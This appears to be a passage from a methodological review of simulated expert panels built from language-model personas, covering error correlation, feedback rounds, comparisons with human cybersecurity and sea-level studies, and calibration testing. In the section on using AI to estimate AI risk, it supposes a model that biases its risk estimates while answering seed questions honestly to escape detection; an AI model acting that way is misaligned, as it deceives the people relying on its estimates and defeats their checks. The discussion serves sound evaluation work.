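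For a factual quantity, the organiser should use a short role or none, and leave out the invented biography. Personas make more sense for value judgements, where the organiser wants panellists with different outlooks and there is no correct answer. However, it is hard to show that the personas disagree in the way real people do. Some researchers try to achieve this by building each persona from a real respondent's past answers.

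### Why adding panellists may add little

A thousand simulated panellists can answer in an afternoon, so it is tempting to make the panel very large. But averaging only cancels errors that differ between panellists. Suppose that the errors of n panellists all have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

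The average of m fully independent panellists would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective size of the panel:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation between panellists is r, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent panellists. For illustration, at r = 0.8, five panellists are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and fifty are still equivalent to only 1.2. At r = 0.3, five are equivalent to 2.3 and fifty to 3.2.

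Even this makes the panel look better than it is, because a correlation doesn't measure an error that is the same on every question. If all the panellists underestimate every river's peak flow by 20%, their average will also be 20% too low.

### One base model or several

The measured correlations mostly come from panels of models that judge or label text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

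*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation among ten downloadable models when they judged which of two answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations, which differed in model and prompt, to check product labels for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective size | Ceiling (1/r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
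| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, while the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5. This comparison favors the humans, because any mistake that most annotators made counted as the correct answer.

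Models also tend to make the same mistake when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even those from different companies, so using better models may make a panel less diverse.

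Using models from several developers helps, but it is unclear how much. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the full panel beat each individual judge. Kohli found a much smaller gap, 0.44 against 0.39, and the most correlated pair came from different companies (Anthropic and Google). A panel of personas on one base model is probably closer to the within-family case, and a correlation of 0.53 would cap its effective size at 1.9 independent judges.

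A few strong models from different developers are therefore better than many personas on one model or a long list of weaker models. Five of Kohli's nine models gave 90% of the effective size of all nine, and removing any one of six particular models made the majority vote more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. An organiser needs seed questions to find out which model is best. The same questions will also give the correlation for the organiser's own panel, which may differ from these figures because making a numerical estimate differs from choosing an option.

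It matters whether different models give the same answer, even for value judgements, which have no errors to correlate. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and reported average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even pairs of answers expressing different ideas passed the 0.8 similarity threshold in 20% to 32% of cases. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity, but neither study measured how similar human answers would be.

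Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, made that comparison on contested public questions. They took 195 *New York Times* debates, each with several invited writers, and had five models write essays on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Editors presumably invited writers who would disagree, so a typical group of people might be less varied, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

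### Repeated sampling

A model can answer the same question differently each time because its words are chosen partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness is used. Averaging many answers to the same question removes this randomness and gives the model's typical answer, which still includes its typical error.

Raising the temperature doesn't make one model answer like a panel of different experts. Kohli's panel had an effective size of 2.18 at a temperature of 0 and 2.17 at 0.5. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature from 0 to 2 in conversations between copies of the same model. One model's vocabulary grew 36-fold, but the range of meanings in its conversations shrank.

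Asking directly for different answers works better. When Kim, Chang and colleagues told each model to write a varied set of essays, a typical model produced about half of the distinct arguments the human writers had made, and the five models together produced 73.9%. Together, the models produced nearly all the arguments made by several writers, but only about two-thirds of those made by a single writer. Asking for varied answers can therefore help an organiser list the positions people might take. But the spread of these answers reflects the instruction to vary them, so it doesn't measure how many people hold each position or how uncertain a quantity is.

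Repeated sampling is most useful as a check on the personas. Suppose ten personas each answer a question 20 times. If the answers vary as much within one persona as they do across personas, the personas have made no difference, and the panel is equivalent to one model sampled 200 times.

### What feedback rounds do

Feedback can lead panellists to correct mistakes, as it did with estimates about starfish on the Great Barrier Reef. It can also make them copy the average answer, or agree with the panellists whose answers they see while the panel as a whole stays divided.

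Exchanging answers helps personas on one base model less than it helps human experts, because the personas share the same training and usually the same evidence. It can still lead to corrections, since one answer may contain a consideration that another missed or reveal a mistake such as a misread unit.

In Nóbrega and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the unemployment forecasts fell by an average of 23% between the two rounds. They rightly treat this as growing consensus, but nobody can yet check whether the forecasts for 2060 became more accurate. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* argues that the bandwagon effect is negligible in simulated panels because no panellist has a stronger personality than another. But models can copy each other without pressure from a stronger personality if the prompt encourages it.

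In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) had a panel of 50 copies of a model estimate the time of day of an event. The event had no true time, so the experiment measured only agreement. They arranged the panellists in a ring, with starting estimates running in order around the clock, and showed each panellist only its nearest neighbours' estimates. They prompted each one to give equal weight to its own last estimate and to its neighbours'.

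With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini followed this instruction closely, moving 47% to 49% of the way to its neighbours' average in each round. In all 20 of these runs, neighbours ended up close together while the panel as a whole still covered the entire clock. An evenly spaced ring can stay like this indefinitely because each panellist's neighbours pull it equally in opposite directions. When Hirota and colleagues changed who saw whom, but not how many others each panellist saw, all 25 main runs reached a common answer.

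The clock is an unusual scale because it has no ends, and in an ordinary Delphi every panellist sees the same summary. The result matters more for panels that discuss in subgroups, where an organiser who checks only for agreement within each group could miss a split between groups. It also shows that a prompt can easily create artificial consensus.

Longer conversations between models tend to become repetitive. Kong and colleagues had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning stayed close to where it started, and human discussions on Reddit ranged more widely. They tried 13 remedies, including different personas and a mix of model families, and none reliably restored the variety. A single model continuing from its own text narrowed in a similar way, so the models' influence on each other may not be the cause. A two-round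 panel with a fixed question is very different, but these results give no reason to expect that extra rounds will bring in new ideas.

None of these experiments measured whether feedback moved a panel closer to the truth. An organiser can test this by scoring the seed questions before and after each round. The organiser can also show some panellists a false average. If they move towards it as readily as others move towards the real one, they are imitating the average they were shown. If the seed scores don't improve, the organiser should use the first-round answers. The organiser should keep those answers in any case, because later rounds can erase the original disagreement.

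### Combining the answers

No formula for combining votes can recover independent information that the votes don't contain. Kohli tried weighting the models by past accuracy and using a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

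Averaging whole distributions is still the better method, but it can't correct overconfidence that all the panellists share. If every simulated panellist gives nearly the same narrow interval, the pooled interval will be just as narrow. The organiser will then have to widen it according to how often the panel's intervals contained the true answers to the seed questions.

Agreement within a simulated panel is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Margins of error have the same problem. The 18 personas in Nóbrega and colleagues' study gave forecasts of the 2060 unemployment rate with a final standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of 18, as one would for independent respondents, gives a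 standard error of about 1 point. That is the precision of GPT-4 Turbo's average answer under those personas, and the true unemployment rate could differ from that average by much more than 1 point.

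## Estimates of unknown quantities compared with human panels

*Scalable Delphi*, by Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, is one of the most thorough tests of simulated panels on factual quantities. The panels estimated quantities such as the chance that a cyberattack succeeds, or how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea by 2100. Nobody can look up the answers, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels indirectly. They asked seed questions, which have known answers, changed the evidence to see whether the estimates responded, and repeated three studies that human experts had already done. They consider a panel disqualified if it fails either of the first two tests, but treat disagreement with human experts only as a warning, because the experts may be wrong.

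Each panel consists of five personas run on one base model. For the cybersecurity questions, the personas include a specialist in defending networks, an analyst of criminal groups and a compliance officer. The same model also acts as the mediator, summarising the answers between rounds without recommending a value.

A three-round human Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Repeating one of the human studies with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

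### Predicting a hidden score

The seed questions came from three computer security benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Each benchmark publishes the share of tasks that each AI agent (a language model with tools for acting on a computer) completes. Lorenz and Fritz hid one published result at a time, showed the personas all the others along with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing figure. They used a single round and no mediator, so the results measure the accuracy of the five personas' average estimate, not of the full Delphi procedure.

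| Benchmark | Results to predict | Correlation with the truth (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the other agents' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BountyBench | 30 | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

These figures are impressive, and two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. The BountyBench correlations somewhat overstate the panels' skill, though. That benchmark has three types of task, and agents repair between 25% and 90% of security flaws but detect at most 12.5% of them, so knowing that repair is easier than detection is enough to get a high correlation. Guessing the average for each type of task gives 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

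The panels' accuracy depended on knowing which agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz removed all names and descriptions and left only the numbers, the correlation fell to 0.30 within BountyBench's task types, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. A negative correlation looks worse than guessing, but the design of the test can produce it. Suppose five agents score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A panel that knows nothing else will guess something close to the average of the scores it can see, which is 25 when the 50 is hidden and 35 when the 10 is hidden. The best agent gets the lowest guess. (Cooke's coin example shows the same bias.)

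Revealing the agents' names accounted for most of the improvement, and describing the benchmark alone made hardly any difference. For example, one persona used the names to judge that GPT-4o was probably weaker than an agent that had scored 38% and clearly stronger than one that had scored 22.5%, so it estimated 30%.

The models could have memorised some of the Cybench results, because an early version of that benchmark came out before their training data ended. To check for this, Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for each agent's score without showing them any other results or descriptions. The average error rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1. They also looked at agents whose results came out after the training data ended, and found errors of 5.3 and 6.7 points, only slightly higher than for the full set. Memorised scores are therefore unlikely to explain the panels' success.

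The personas' plausible ranges were less reliable than their best estimates. They contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals, but a decision-maker who sees a "plausible range" will probably expect it to contain the true value more often than that.

### Questions without closely related data

For every hidden Cybench score, the panel could see 19 other scores on the same tasks, measured in the same way. Real elicitations rarely offer such closely related data. An expert estimating how AI will change the number of cyberattacks gets a description of the scenario and perhaps one current figure. An organiser who had 19 closely related answers could probably manage without a panel.

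Success at predicting hidden scores may therefore not carry over to the questions for which people convene panels. *Scalable Delphi* provides some evidence of this. The largest deviation on CyberGym came where the hidden agent had beaten every agent the panel could see, so the panel had to extrapolate beyond the data. In the memory check, which removed the related scores, GPT-5.1's error was 18.9 points, hardly better than the 20.0 points from guessing the average of the other agents. This was a harsh test, since the question did not describe the agents and some of them were newer than the model's training data, but it still suggests that much of the panel's accuracy came from the supplied scores.

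Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *OpenEstimate*. They wrote 178 questions by filtering large datasets on randomly chosen conditions. One is about the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The answer is easy to calculate from the data, but probably nobody has published it. The models had to answer from general knowledge, giving a probability distribution for each quantity.

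Renda and colleagues compared these answers with averages of a few records drawn at random, such as five patients or five job adverts. Most models' errors were no smaller on average than those from five records, and some were much larger. They also compared one model, o4-mini, with estimates from 30 records. It came closer to the truth on 9% of the questions about jobs, 38% of those about health and 51% of those about company finance. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

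An estimate as informative as data from five patients is still useful when no patient data are available. Combining o4-mini's estimates with real records also usually gave better answers than the records alone. But these results are much weaker than a correlation of 0.97, and the main difference is that the models here were not given closely related answers. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

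An organiser can allow for this when choosing seed questions. If the main question comes with one baseline figure and a page of background, each seed question should come with only that much information. The Meuse study did something similar by withholding the gauge records from its experts.

### Two human panels that disagreed

Lorenz and Fritz repeated human studies with simulated panels, which had to answer the kind of question that organisers really put to experts. The earlier of the two cybersecurity studies, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), asked how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malicious software, one stage of an attack, with help from an AI system. It put the chance without AI at 25%, then described five systems of increasing ability, each by the hardest security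 puzzle it could solve.

The experts worked in two groups that reached very different conclusions. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable AI system would help them a great deal. Group B thought the puzzles were much tidier than real attacks and revealed little about them. For the most capable system, group A's final estimates averaged 72% and group B's 38%.

Across the five systems, the two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from group A by 5.0 points, and Lorenz and Fritz point out that this is closer than the human panels were to each other. Opus 4.1's panel gave higher estimates than group A and differed from it by 12.8 points.

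This comparison is weaker than it sounds. Group A had four members and group B had three, and from the third system onwards only three members of A and two of B gave estimates. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle and discussed it within their group before giving a final answer, so the 16.6 points partly reflect how the two discussions diverged. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had changed what they thought they should be judging.

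When two reference panels are far apart, being close to one of them is also fairly easy. According to the published estimates, someone who ignored the puzzles and answered 25% every time would have differed from group B by only 6.1 points. That person would have differed from group A by about 23 points, so GPT-5.1's closeness to group A is informative. But nobody knows which group was right, and a panel 5.0 points from group A must be at least 11.6 points from group B.

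The expert personas made little difference here. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced them with five identical "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting events), the panel's estimates changed by 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1.

### Probabilities, counts and an ambiguous question

The other cybersecurity study covered a whole ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues, including Fritz, approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The nine experts used the IDEA protocol to estimate how AI systems of five levels of ability would change ten quantities. These included probabilities, such as the chance that one step of the attack succeeds, as well as counts and sums of money.

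The simulated panels' estimates of the probabilities were close to the human medians. All the panels started from the same baseline figures, though, and a probability cannot go above 100%, so there was limited room to disagree. Counts have no such ceiling. These are the final medians for the most capable AI system:

| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
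| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

A risk model multiplies such factors together, so the differences compound. Multiplying the medians gives 12,000 attempts a year for the human panel, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. The written reasons don't explain the gap between the two simulated panels, because one cited police action and a crowded criminal market as limits on growth as often as the other.

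Murray, Quarks and colleagues had also built their own simulated panel, with five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the probabilities it was within 6% of the human experts on average and never more than 15% away. On the counts and sums of money its estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%, and its increase in total risk was in some cases less than a tenth of the human one. It also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system, although the prompt explained that this system could do everything the weaker one could. (The humans made mistakes too. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing.)

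Sonnet 4.5 gave counts well below the human experts' and Opus 4.1 gave counts far above them, although both models come from the same company. The prompts differed, which may be part of the reason. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), language models generally rated a set of security risks lower than human experts did. Raising a simulated panel's estimates to correct for this would have made the disagreement worse with Opus 4.1.

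One large gap between the models' and the experts' estimates arose because most of the personas started from a different baseline than the experts. According to the experts' worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. Read literally, that includes the victims who pay nothing, which gives a baseline of 0.30 × $550,000, or $165,000. Four of the five personas on each model started from this figure, while the human experts all started from $550,000.

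Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question to ask clearly for the amount paid by those who pay. GPT-5.1's panel then stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Opus 4.1's panel started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times that median for the most capable system.

The models' reading fits the original wording at least as well as the humans' does, so the gap measured a difference in interpretation rather than an error by the models. Treating the human answer as correct would have hidden a flaw in the questionnaire. A simulated panel could be very useful for finding such flaws before real experts see the questions.

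The feedback round made the problem harder to spot. One Opus 4.1 persona had read the question as the humans did and estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported a panel average of $254,000, the persona described itself as an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000, which fits neither reading. The problem was also hard to spot because the calculation behind the $165,000 appeared only in Opus 4.1's longer working, not in its written reasons, and an organiser may not be able to see that working or think to check it.

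### Ice sheets

The third human study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), is much larger and better known. It brought together 22 specialists in two workshops of two days each. The specialists gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea. They did this for three ice sheets, two warming scenarios and four dates from 2050 to 2300. Their estimates were then weighted by Cooke's method and combined. With high warming, the ice sheets' estimated contribution to sea-level rise by 2050 had a median of 12 cm and a 90% range of 1 to 38 cm.

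Lorenz and Fritz had usable answers from 14 of the specialists and pooled them with equal weights. For 2050 with high warming, the human median was 120 mm, while GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both gave about 65 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human median, but Opus 4.1's was much closer. The two models differed by a factor of 2.6 for that year.

(The models' figures should not be set directly against the published 12 cm. That number includes a background rise of 0.76 mm a year, or 38 mm by 2050, which Lorenz and Fritz say they left out of theirs. Adding it would bring the models to about 103 mm.)

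A median half the size of the human one is not necessarily an error. The true figure for 2050 is unknown, and 65 mm is well inside the specialists' 90% range even without the adjustment. The study came out before the models' training data ended, so its results may have been in that data. If they were, the models didn't reproduce them.

In all three human studies, the simulated panels' estimates were closest to the human panels' near a known starting point, that is, for small increases in AI ability or dates in the near future. The estimates differed more when the question required extrapolating far beyond the data. Human experts are also least certain about these questions, and organisers most need help with them.

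Lorenz and Fritz also used the ice sheets to show how easily a simulated panel can take in new evidence. They added measurements made after the 2018 workshops and ran GPT-5.1's panel again. Its medians fell by 11% to 28%, and the one for 2300 with high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 mm. They don't claim that a change of this size was right, and there is reason to doubt it. The new measurements covered a few years and showed the ice sheets adding 0.1 to 0.2 mm more than the earlier trend, with margins of error between 0.3 and 0.6 mm. Evidence this weak should hardly change a forecast for 2300, let alone lower it by a fifth. An organiser who updates a panel this way should also run it with irrelevant text of the same length, to see how much the estimates change without relevant evidence.

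### What feedback and revision change

On the ransomware questions, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points.

This is expected, because each model's panel received only its own summary. But an organiser who used a single model would see five experts agreeing to within half a point and could not know that another model's panel had settled more than four points away. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models, not by the final spread.

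The human experts also moved towards each other, but they kept more of their disagreement. Lorenz and Fritz's measure of spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 among the humans and from 0.49 to 0.19 among the Opus 4.1 personas. The GPT-5.1 personas hardly disagreed at the start, and their spread fell from 0.10 to 0.08.

Revision can also go wrong when a model works alone. In the summer of 2025, a researcher asked ten language models to estimate two quantities, using the questions that a SHELF facilitator would ask a human expert. The quantities were the length of the largest living giant squid and how much UK mortality would fall if air pollution met the World Health Organization's guideline. The models had to rely only on a supplied evidence file, and each estimated both quantities five times.

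All ten models gave coherent and well-argued first answers. Their final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres, which the researcher thought a reasonable spread for human experts too, although no human panel answered alongside them. When prompted to check their answers, as the protocol required, about half of the models sometimes changed their numbers in a way that contradicted their own reasoning, and one did so consistently. For example, a model might write that its upper limit was too low and then reduce it.

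This is a serious weakness because the checking step is meant to catch mistakes, but it is easy to detect. An organiser can record each answer before and after the check, compare the direction of the change with the stated reason, and reject any revision where the two conflict.

### Using AI to estimate the risks of AI

Jackson and colleagues describe an AI risk-modelling workshop where much of the interest in simulated experts came from a shortage of people who understand both AI and the field it might affect. Some participants suggested professional forecasters as a partial substitute, but others doubted that general forecasting skill would be enough for such technical questions.

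Jackson and colleagues call the results from simulated experts promising, but they say that nobody has yet shown the estimates to be accurate in absolute terms. They also note that disagreement between groups of human experts makes the human baseline itself uncertain. (Malcolm Murray, who led both of the human cybersecurity studies, is one of the co-authors.)

A further problem applies to the cybersecurity studies but not to the ice sheet studies. When a language model estimates how dangerous language models are, it is assessing systems like itself. A capable model might recognise that its answers will affect how people regulate or use AI, which could bias its estimates. Comparing several models would not remove a bias that they all share. Seed questions might not reveal it either, if the model answers harmless questions honestly and distorts only its answers to important ones.

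Jackson and colleagues still recommend using simulated experts, in a structured procedure like those for human panels and with human experts overseeing the results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues did a version of this by having one cybersecurity expert review every simulated estimate of AI's effect and identify implausible ones. Such a review will catch absurd numbers, but it is less likely to catch a plausible number that is three times too low, particularly if the reviewer sees the model's answer before forming an opinion. Asking the reviewer to estimate a random sample of the quantities before seeing the model's figures would be a stronger check.

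## Testing whether stated uncertainty can be trusted

A panel's best guess can be close to the truth while its stated range is far too narrow. A decision-maker who plans for the bad end of that range will then be underprepared. The organiser of a simulated panel can check its ranges with seed questions, whose answers the organiser already knows, as Cooke's method does for human experts. Having a model answer 200 of these questions costs little more than having it answer 20, but it is hard to find questions whose answers were not in the model's training data.

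### The seed-question test

The test has five steps.

1. Write seed questions that resemble the target questions in subject, units and difficulty, and supply the same amount of evidence with each. If the target question looks ten years ahead, questions about next month are a poor test.
2. Use answers that nobody had published when the base model's training data ended. Unpublished measurements are best, but very recent official statistics will also do.
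3. Run the panel exactly as it will run on the target questions, with the same personas, evidence and feedback rounds, and collect 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.
4. Count how many true values fall inside the 90% intervals, and how many fall above and below them.
5. Calculate the calibration and informativeness scores, set any weights, and check the weighted panel on seed questions that played no part in setting them.

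A prompt that asks for an interval should state the probability level. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, found that GPT-5.4's intervals contained the truth 75% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% intervals, and 68% of the time when it named no level. *Scalable Delphi* asked only for plausible ranges, which may be one reason those ranges missed so often.

Suppose a panel's 90% intervals contain the truth in 11 of 20 seed questions. A calibrated panel would average 18. If the questions are independent, the chance that a calibrated panel gets 11 or fewer is

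Σ C(20, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(20 − k), for k from 0 to 11,

which is about 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000. The organiser can safely conclude that the intervals are too narrow. A count of 15 would be much weaker evidence, since a calibrated panel does that badly about 4% of the time.

Twenty questions are enough to reveal severe overconfidence but not to measure it precisely. If a panel's intervals contain the true answer to 11 of the 20, their long-run rate might be anywhere from about 32% to 77%.

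### Related seed questions

This calculation assumes that a miss on one question doesn't make a miss on another more likely, which is often false for real seed questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes a panel on political violence with 21 seed questions, eight of which asked how many terrorist attacks occurred in different regions in 2016. If that year was unusually violent worldwide, a perfectly calibrated expert could miss several of the eight for that one reason.

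Calleo's correction replaces the number of seed questions N in Cooke's formula with a smaller effective number, N/δ. The design effect δ measures how much dependence between the questions inflates the formula's statistic. Calleo estimates it from the pattern of each expert's answers, assuming that questions are more closely related if they share a region, a period or a type of quantity. In three panels, 21, 18 and 20 seed questions carried about as much information as 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. On the third panel, about oil and economic growth, the best expert had a statistic of 11.2 and a calibration score of 0.011. Dividing the statistic by the design effect of 1.83 reduces it to 6.1 and raises the score to about 0.1, so the expert no longer seems clearly miscalibrated.

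The same adjustment can be applied roughly to the example above. If the 20 questions were equivalent to only 11 independent ones, 11 hits out of 20 would be like 6 out of 11. A calibrated panel would score that low about 3 times in 1,000, nearly 50 times as often as if all 20 questions were independent, but the result is still strong evidence of overconfidence. For 15 hits out of 20, the chance of a calibrated panel scoring that low rises from 4% to about 9%.

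Adding more questions of the same kind makes the problem worse. In Calleo's simulations with closely related seed questions, up to 25% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with 20 questions, and up to 68% did with 100. This matters for testing language models because it is easy to generate a thousand questions from one dataset. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent questions.

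Human experts' calibration may also look worse than it is. Calleo rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75% had calibration scores below 0.05, but the share fell to 53% with an assumed design effect of 2. A model and human experts therefore need to answer the same seed questions for a fair comparison.

No correction can fully separate bad luck from bias, because every panellist faces the same set of outcomes. If all the true values turn out higher than expected, the year may have been unusual or the panel may always guess too low. The second explanation is quite plausible for personas that share a base model. Seed questions from different years, places and subjects make it easier to tell which explanation is right, and Calleo recommends recording these attributes when writing the questions. The correction is mainly useful for interpreting a score. In the simulations,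 using corrected scores as weights made the pooled answers slightly worse, if anything, because most of the experts with low uncorrected scores really were miscalibrated.

### How often models' intervals contain the truth

Three recent studies measured how often models' intervals contained the correct answer. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity few people know. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, wrote 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the answers from raw data so that the models could not repeat a published figure. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the silver supply deficit in 2025, and let the models search a collection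 of articles.

| Study | Models | Stated level | Intervals that contained the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epstein and colleagues | Several models, 2025 | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Eleven, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 62% to 79% |

All the models were overconfident, but how overconfident they were depended heavily on the questions. In Qin and Andriushchenko's study, most models' intervals contained the true answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% when it was above 100,000. This is a problem for panels that estimate attack counts or sums of money, which can be that large.

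More capable models generally did better, so the models of late 2026, which none of these studies tested, may be less overconfident. Hobor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning had no consistent effect. In a small follow-up test, web search increased the typical error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. The organiser should therefore test a panel with the same tools and evidence it will use later.

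These figures don't show that models are worse calibrated than individual experts, whose 90% intervals may contain the truth only about half the time. The experts' figure comes from different questions, and none of these studies put its own questions to human experts. But the standard for a model is a human panel's pooled distribution, which is usually much better calibrated than an individual expert's intervals.

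An organiser can often repair intervals that are too narrow. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction, which sets the width of new intervals according to past errors. For each seed question, the organiser divides the distance between the best guess and the truth by the width of the stated interval. With 20 seed questions and a 90% target, the organiser takes the 19th smallest ratio. If it is 1.5, each new interval should extend 1.5 times the stated width on either side of the best guess. A guess of 400 with an interval from 350 to 450 would get a new interval from 250 to 550.

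This correction brought most of Hobor and colleagues' intervals close to the 95% target. A similar correction achieved the 99% coverage that Epstein and colleagues wanted, and it improved by 54% a score that penalises both misses and unnecessary width. However, the method only works if the panel's errors on the target questions resemble its errors on the seed questions. For example, a panel's errors about ordinary river floods may be a poor guide to its errors about a once-in-1,000-years flood. The correction also doesn't fix a biased best guess. On American health statistics, for example, the models' median guess was 18% when the median true value was 40%.

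### Comparisons with expert forecasters

Most direct comparisons of language models with expert forecasters use yes-or-no questions about future events. When Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced the benchmark ForecastBench in 2025, expert forecasters were more accurate than the best language model. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, also from 2025, found that the best models beat the crowd on a public forecasting site but not a group of experts. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results may not hold for those of late 2026.

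Even if the models clearly won on such questions, their intervals would still be untested. A forecaster who gives the probability of an event doesn't estimate its size, so these questions can't show whether a model's estimate of size would be wrong by a factor of ten. When a panel estimates counts or costs, that kind of error matters most.

### Probability distributions as a starting point for data

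Statisticians sometimes ask experts for a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that describes what the experts believe about a quantity before seeing the data, and then update it with the data. Another way to test a model's stated uncertainty is therefore to check whether combining its prior with a small dataset makes predictions better or worse than using the data alone.

*Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) compared priors from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 with those of six psychology researchers on typical effect sizes and correlations in the researchers' fields. Most models centred their effect sizes on 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4 centred them on about 0.5. The models' distributions for correlations had little in common with the researchers', and telling a model to answer as an expert in a particular subfield made no noticeable difference.

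That comparison tested only resemblance, because nobody knew the true answers. Selby and colleagues also asked for typical December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities, which they could check against weather records. They counted how many real observations a simple statistical model needed to make better predictions than the language model's prior. In many cases, the simple model needed only two, the smallest number the test allowed.

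A later method, AutoElicit (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025), asks a model the same question in many different wordings and combines the answers into one prior. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) tested this approach with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, asking the models to estimate how strongly each feature of a problem affects an outcome, such as how much a house's size affects its price.

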